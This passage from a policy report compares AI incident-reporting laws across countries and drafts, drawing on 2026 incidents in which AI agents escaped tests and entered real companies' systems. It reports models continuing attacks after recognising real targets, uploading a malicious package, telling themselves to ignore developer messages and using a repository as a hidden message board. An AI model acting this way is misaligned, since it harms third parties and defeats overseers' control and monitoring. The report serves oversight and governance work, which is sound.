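The Act therefore requires companies to manage risks and report on that work, but not to file a separate report when an incident occurs. A company whose agents broke into another firm would have to respond, and the break-in might appear in the results it submits, but Article 32 sets no deadline that starts with the incident. Other Korean laws set reporting deadlines of 24 hours for hacking incidents and 72 hours for serious leaks of personal data. Like Australia's existing duties, these duties mostly fall on the organisation whose systems or data are affected.

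It is also unclear how far Article 32 applies to models that a laboratory has not released. The law firm Shin & Kim summarises the Act's definition of an AI developer as someone who "develops and provides AI". A laboratory that has released nothing would not fit that definition. A company that sells one model and tests another internally is a developer, but it could argue that the duties apply only to the model it sells.

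### Five years of documents

Operators of high-impact systems must manage risks, explain the system's results where technically possible, protect users and arrange human supervision. They must also document these measures. The default retention period for these records is five years, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

This is much longer than China's six months, but the records are different. The Korean documents describe the operator's safeguards, such as who may interrupt the system and how staff can reverse its actions, but don't have to include a log of each decision. An official investigating the faulty hiring tool could read the company's four-year-old plan for human oversight, yet might find no record of whom the tool rejected last week.

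### No fines for at least a year

The South Korean government has promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it will not investigate companies or impose administrative sanctions. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials may extend the period, depending on international standards and the market. It could end in January 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a support desk helps companies work out whether the Act covers them.

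The fines will be small even afterwards. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* gives a maximum of 30 million won, or about $20,300. The government can fine a company only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. Such a fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, so the order matters more than the fine.

Amazon Web Services has praised the emphasis on guidance as an example for other countries, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). As a large supplier of AI services, it has an obvious interest in light enforcement, though the delay also gives smaller companies time to learn what the law requires. The drawback of the delay is that nobody yet knows how the ministry would judge a company that monitored its models badly.

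Legislators already want to amend the Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies limit an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems, which addresses the kind of failure OpenAI had in July. As the article describes them, none of the nine would require reports of individual incidents. In September a working group began drafting further amendments, and agents are among the topics it is considering (이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*).

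### One crash in two countries

Suppose a recruitment website operates in both countries and uses the same AI agent to screen job applications. The agent's model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On 2 December 2026, a faulty update makes the agent flood the company's servers with requests until the website crashes. No data leaks, but refunds to employers cost the company the equivalent of 6 million yuan in each country.

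| Local time | Event | China's incident measures | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December, 09:00 | The website crashes | No duty to report until the company is aware | No duty to report |
| 09:40 | Staff find that the agent caused the crash and switch it off | The four hours start | The company must already have arrangements for people to intervene |
| 11:00 | The company estimates its loss at 6 million yuan | The incident is "relatively major" | No equivalent grade |
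| 13:40 | | Deadline for the first report | No report |
| 5 December, 13:40 | | Remaining details due, under the official form | No report |
| 3 January 2027 | | Final report due, if the company finished dealing with the incident on 4 December | No report |

The company might argue that its four hours began at 11:00, when it learned that the loss exceeded 5 million yuan, so it could report as late as 15:00. That would be risky, since an official could reply that the company knew about the crash at 09:40 and should have estimated the loss sooner.

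In China, the company must keep the network logs from that morning until at least 2 June 2027. In South Korea, hiring is a high-impact use, so the company must keep the documents on its safeguards for five years. However, the AI Basic Act does not require it to keep a record of the requests that crashed the website.

If the update had instead made the agent reject every applicant over 60 while the website kept running, the company would probably not have to report anything under either law.

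## How the rules compare, and the proposals to change them

A company whose AI agent escapes from a test may have to report it within hours in one country and not at all in another. The table compares eleven regimes. Five already bind companies: the American crash order, California's law, the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and the Chinese and South Korean laws. The fourth column gives two answers, the first about internal models and the second about near misses.

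| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Internal models; near misses | Deadline | Recipient | Logging duty | Who investigates | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | Vehicle companies that NHTSA names | Crash with automation on in the last 30 seconds | Only on public roads; no | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | NHTSA | None | NHTSA | Most of each report | About $139 million for a related series |
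| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Provider, sometimes deployer | Serious harm, or breach of fundamental rights | Mostly no; no | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | Automatic logs, kept for six months | Provider, then authority | No duty to publish | National law for late reports; €15 million or 3% of turnover for missing logs |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Provider | The same harms; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Disputed; only as background | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Incident records for five years under the Code, but no duty to log test runs | Provider; AI Office can appoint experts | No duty to publish | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
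| California | Frontier developers | Certain harms, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Yes; no | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services | None | No investigation required | Yearly totals | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | As in California | Yes; no | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Department of Financial Services | None | No investigation required | Yearly totals | $1 million, then $3 million |
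| Illinois (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | As in California | Yes; no | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Emergency agency and attorney general | None | No investigation required, but a yearly audit from 2028 | Audit summaries | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers | Theft of weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm or deception | Yes; no | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Commerce Department | None | Licensed assessor, for very large developers | Redacted audit reports | $1 million per violation per day |
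| US federal guidance (voluntary) | Developers and testers of capable agents | Control incident | Yes; yes | None | NIST, NSA and CISA | Tamper-resistant logs advised | Developer, ideally with outside auditors | Notice to the public advised | None |
| Australia (promised) | Frontier companies operating there | Undecided | Undecided | "Rapid" | The government | Undecided | Undecided | Safety frameworks | "Significant" |
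| China | Network operators | Damage to networks or data above set thresholds | Only if they cause such damage; some security defects | 1 to 4 hours | Mostly the internet regulator | Network logs, kept for six months | Operator | No duty to publish | Set by other laws |
| South Korea | Developers above 10^26 operations, under further conditions | No single incident | Unclear; no | None | Science ministry | Documents on safeguards, not logs | Company | No incident reports | 30 million won |

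The table leaves out the White House's October demand for immediate disclosure, which defines no incident and sets no penalty.

Logging and reporting duties seldom cover the same system. EU law will require logs from a hiring tool but not from a hacking test of a frontier model. The American frontier laws cover the test but require no logs, so a developer could file a complete report and still have no logs for an investigator to read. China's network logs would record where an agent connected but not why.

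CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. It finds broad agreement that developers should assess risks and publish safety frameworks, but much less agreement on which models and harms the rules should cover. It also finds that moderate state bills became law while the strictest ones failed. The July escape may have changed the politics, but legislators will probably still find it easier to widen the definition of an incident than to create a power to shut models down.

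### When OpenAI's report would have been due

Suppose that every regime had covered the July escape, which several arguably did not. The due date would then depend on the length of the deadline and on the signal that started it:

| Deadline runs from | 24 hours | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test | 28 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
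| 5 July, when staff found an internal service compromised | 6 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 19 July, when a monitoring tool raised an alert | 20 July | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models to the break-in | 21 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

OpenAI published a statement about the incident on 21 July. If it had sent that statement to every authority the same day, it would have met all the deadlines in the bottom row, but not China's four-hour deadline. A shorter deadline running from 20 July would therefore have made little difference to this incident.

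The date from which a deadline is counted matters more than its length. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings the report forward by 12 days, while counting from 27 June instead of 20 July brings it forward by 23. Any deadline of five days or less, counted from either of the two earlier signals, would have given an official the report before the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. A 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to file during the attack or a week after it ended, depending on which signal started the count.

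Counting the reporting deadline from the first alert would be unfair to companies, because most alerts in a hacking test are false alarms. Irregular runs such tests for several AI developers, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that existing tools flag most of the attacks a model is supposed to make in them. A law could instead give companies a fixed time to find out what an alert means. With three days to investigate and 72 hours to report, a count that started on 27 June would have ended on 3 July.

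### Gemini and three real companies

Google also had an incident, in May 2026, and did not tell the public about it for four months. Irregular had given Google's Gemini model a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a computer and retrieve hidden information. The target was an invented company's software inside a test environment, but the company shared its name with a real one, and someone had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet.

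*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in one run Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a real company's protected system, and that in two others it used login details it found in a public repository to enter other companies' systems. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that Google found no damage, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini apparently took no information.

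Irregular informed the developers concerned in late July. Google made sure the three companies knew, but confirmed the incidents publicly only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed similar incidents in Irregular's tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Meta's model had also attacked a real company that shared a name with an invented one.

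Google had not disclosed the incident because it did not consider it misalignment. It called the attacks a case of "mistaken identity", and its head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said "the model acted appropriately", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). This is a fairly convincing description of Gemini's behaviour, since the exercise required a break-in, the name matched, and Gemini stopped without anyone telling it to.

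That is a poor reason for silence, though, because the companies needed to fix their passwords whatever Gemini had believed, and other developers needed to know that the test environment was online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) likewise describes the company's own cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But Anthropic published them six days after finding them, while Google waited roughly seven weeks after hearing from Irregular.

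Few of the rules would have required Google to report. The state laws would not apply, because nobody was hurt and Gemini did not deceive Google. Under the FRONTIER Act, Google could argue that it never lost control of the model, which stopped by itself. Even the federal guidance does not clearly apply, because a control incident requires "uninstructed" actions, and the exercise told Gemini to break in. The EU's Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and its five-day deadline, counted from late July, would have fallen around the start of August, but Google could have relied on the AI Act's exclusion for research. OpenAI's proposed amendment to California's law fits the incident best, because it was written for break-ins at other organisations.

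The frontier laws also do not require outside testers to report incidents. Irregular, one such tester, knew about incidents at four developers but wrote that it had waited for its customers' announcements before publishing its own account.

### From event to notice

| Incident (2026) | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
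| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July, from Irregular | No public date | 18 September |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | 12 August at the latest | 10 September | Late September |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's model sends a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Agents leave a UK government test | From 25 July | 28 July | No public date | 4 August |

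In the four company cases with complete dates, the companies seem to have taken longer to notice the event than to report it. Anthropic took at least 85 days to discover its earliest break-in and three more to start notifying the organisations. A reporting deadline would do little to shorten such delays without a duty to monitor.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, detected its incident fastest. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the test began. AISI contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). It was monitoring its network during the test, whereas Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts. AISI then took six days to tell OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved.

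Several companies looked for incidents only because another company had disclosed one. Anthropic started its review after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. It then worked with Irregular, which informed OpenAI and other developers of problems in the same test environment. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a search it began after the Hugging Face attack. A confidential report to a state office might not have prompted any of these searches, which is a strong argument for quickly sharing warnings with other developers.

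### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 5 September, after outsiders exposed its agents' takeover of a German wiki, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such events. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. The framework is voluntary, and the reports go to the public instead of to an authority.

Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment staff then review. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company publishes a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving third parties, take longer. OpenAI may issue an early notice, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think reviewers wrongly withheld a case can appeal to senior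 leaders.

The first six reports included these:

- An unreleased model added instructions to its own working summaries, some of which told it to ignore messages from the developer.
- A model searched public code for other people's access keys, failed to get the data it needed and invented a company's earnings.
- Agents in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board.

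The state laws would not clearly have required a report on any of these, so OpenAI's framework covers more kinds of behaviour than they do. It is weaker on the cases that matter most to outsiders, those involving third parties, because it handles them most slowly. The first batch did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had documented more than a month earlier.

A framework limited to misalignment also lets a company leave out an incident like Gemini's by calling it a mistake. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Until those criteria exist, companies may differ on whether to publicly report the same kind of break-in.

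### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published seven recommendations for mandatory reporting two days after OpenAI's framework appeared. Most of them have a precedent somewhere, though often for a different technology or only on paper:

| GovAI recommends | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | US federal guidance, which is voluntary |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | US state laws, for a few kinds of incident |
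| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | FRONTIER Act, for very large developers |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible | China's standard for agent identities |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | EU logging rules for face searches |
| Test legal protection for candid, early reports | US Aviation Safety Reporting System |
| Check that companies fix failures, and share the lessons | FRONTIER Act's correction plans, for very large developers |

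Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker, but covering tests and internal use matters even more. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommended a legal duty that would begin only after a model's deployment. That duty would not have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, or anything that happened in Irregular's tests.

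### What should trigger a report

Legislators like triggers based on harm because companies and courts can recognise a death or a billion dollars in damage. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the government would hear about a disaster of that size anyway. They would instead require a report when an event is likely to change what officials or the public understand about the risks. They suggest unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures as possible triggers. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but a report could be required without either.

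A harm-based rule misses incidents like Anthropic's three, in which nobody was injured. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's real systems, recognised that they were real, and carried on. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. An official trying to learn how models behave would still want to know that one model carried on after recognising a real target while another stopped.

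A legal test based on surprise would depend on the company's expectations, so a developer that expects its models to cheat could say that nothing they do is surprising. It would also be hard to fine a company for misjudging what an official would find informative.

A list of observable events would avoid most of this. It could include entering an outside system without permission, evading monitoring, and copying a model's weights. The first item would have covered the Gemini incident without a debate about misalignment. Such a list would soon be out of date, so Arnold and Llerena want a regulator to have narrow powers to revise the reporting rules, including the power to drop events that have become well understood.

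### How many reports an authority could handle

A broad reporting trigger could produce so many reports that important ones are missed. Few cases have been confirmed so far. Anthropic found six problematic runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and METR documented 44 cases across four developers in a review published in May. But researchers at the companies have spoken of hundreds or thousands of escapes. If developers reported 2,000 a year, the office receiving the reports would get about eight each working day.

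The office would not have to investigate each one. The American crash order already gives companies longer to report minor crashes than serious ones. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that companies send a simple notice of urgent events, with details later, and cover much of the rest in periodic reports. Companies could combine and anonymise some of these reports, so that nobody punishes them for looking for problems.

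Periodic reports can arrive too late, as the July escape shows. If OpenAI had put the 27 June warning into a monthly summary due in mid-July, the summary would have arrived after the break-in. Agents that reach the internet without permission should therefore trigger a quick notice even if they have done no damage. Most failed attempts and minor rule-breaking could still be left for the summaries.

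### Confidentiality and legal risk

After the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers asked many of the questions that investigators later pursued. Arnold and Llerena see this as a reason to make incidents public, although they also want to protect companies' confidential information. Immediate publication could expose victims and unfixed flaws. Anthropic said it could not release most of its transcripts at first because it had to protect the affected organisations. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share transcripts.

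These aims conflict less if different people get the information at different times. The victim and the authority need it immediately. Other developers need a technical warning within days, without the victim's name, and the public can have a fuller account after the repair. Authorities in different countries could also share reports. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows this under confidentiality agreements, according to Arnold and Llerena.

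Even a confidential report might be used against the company that wrote it. GovAI proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. A fair objection is that a careless company could escape responsibility by confessing quickly.

A narrower safe harbour would keep the report out of court but still allow the transcripts as evidence. This works only if the company has to keep the transcripts, so a safe harbour without a logging duty would leave victims worse off. The safe harbour should also not protect false or misleading reports like the one Cruise filed in 2023.

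Companies may also face less legal risk than they fear. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acts by itself. Civil claims and other laws remain a risk, and Australia's proposed offence of failing to prevent harm would increase the risk there.

### Company-run and independent investigations

Companies can investigate faster than outsiders. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. An outside team might have needed that time to arrange access. But a company has a stake in how its incidents are explained, and Anthropic was judging its own product when it took the view that the main failure was operational. It was discussing a review with METR that would include all the transcripts and some access to the models.

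METR proposes that investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how that data influenced the model's behaviour. It concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

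The investigators at OpenAI got only part of this. They had transcripts, and Redwood Research thanked the company for arranging conversations with staff. But they could not run the internal model or study its training, so they could explain what the agents were trying to do but not why OpenAI's training had made them willing to do it.

Developers have good reasons to limit such access, since training data are trade secrets and an unreleased model can be dangerous. These are reasons for security checks and supervised work on the company's premises, but not for letting the company choose the questions. A sensible rule would leave the first days of an investigation to the company and require an independent inquiry into the worst cases, with the authority deciding which cases qualify and who investigates. METR would probably gain influence under such a rule, which is another reason for the authority,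 not METR, to make those decisions.

### The records an investigation needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use the possible causes of an incident to work out which records investigators need. They look for causes in how developers built the system, in the circumstances of the task, and in errors the agent made while observing, understanding, deciding or acting. In Gemini's case, the open internet connection and the shared name were circumstances, and mistaking a real company for the invented one was an error of understanding. An investigator would need the network settings to find the open connection and the transcript to find the error.

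They recommend that an incident report name the exact version of the model and system, the tools the agent could use and what those tools let it do. It should also include the relevant parts of the log, without sensitive data. California's four-item report requires none of this. For later investigation, developers should keep:

- every input and output of the model and of the software around it, including written reasoning
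- timestamps and identifiers that connect each entry to a session
- a record of what changed in each new version, including the training data
- what each tool returned to the agent, and any errors

Timestamps may seem trivial, but OpenAI's transcripts lacked them for individual actions.

Ezell and colleagues do not specify a storage period. They suggest a default that developers extend after an incident or for riskier uses, and mention that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default at the time. If companies had kept test transcripts for only 30 days, they would have deleted the evidence of the earliest Anthropic break-ins and the false police tip before anyone looked. Six months would have been enough for every incident in the table of delays, but perhaps not for one of the cases OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which a model had uploaded files to a public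 website in October 2025.

Storage cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of old data for further breaches. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte, storing that much data costs about $1 million a month, less than OpenAI was spending on the search every two days.
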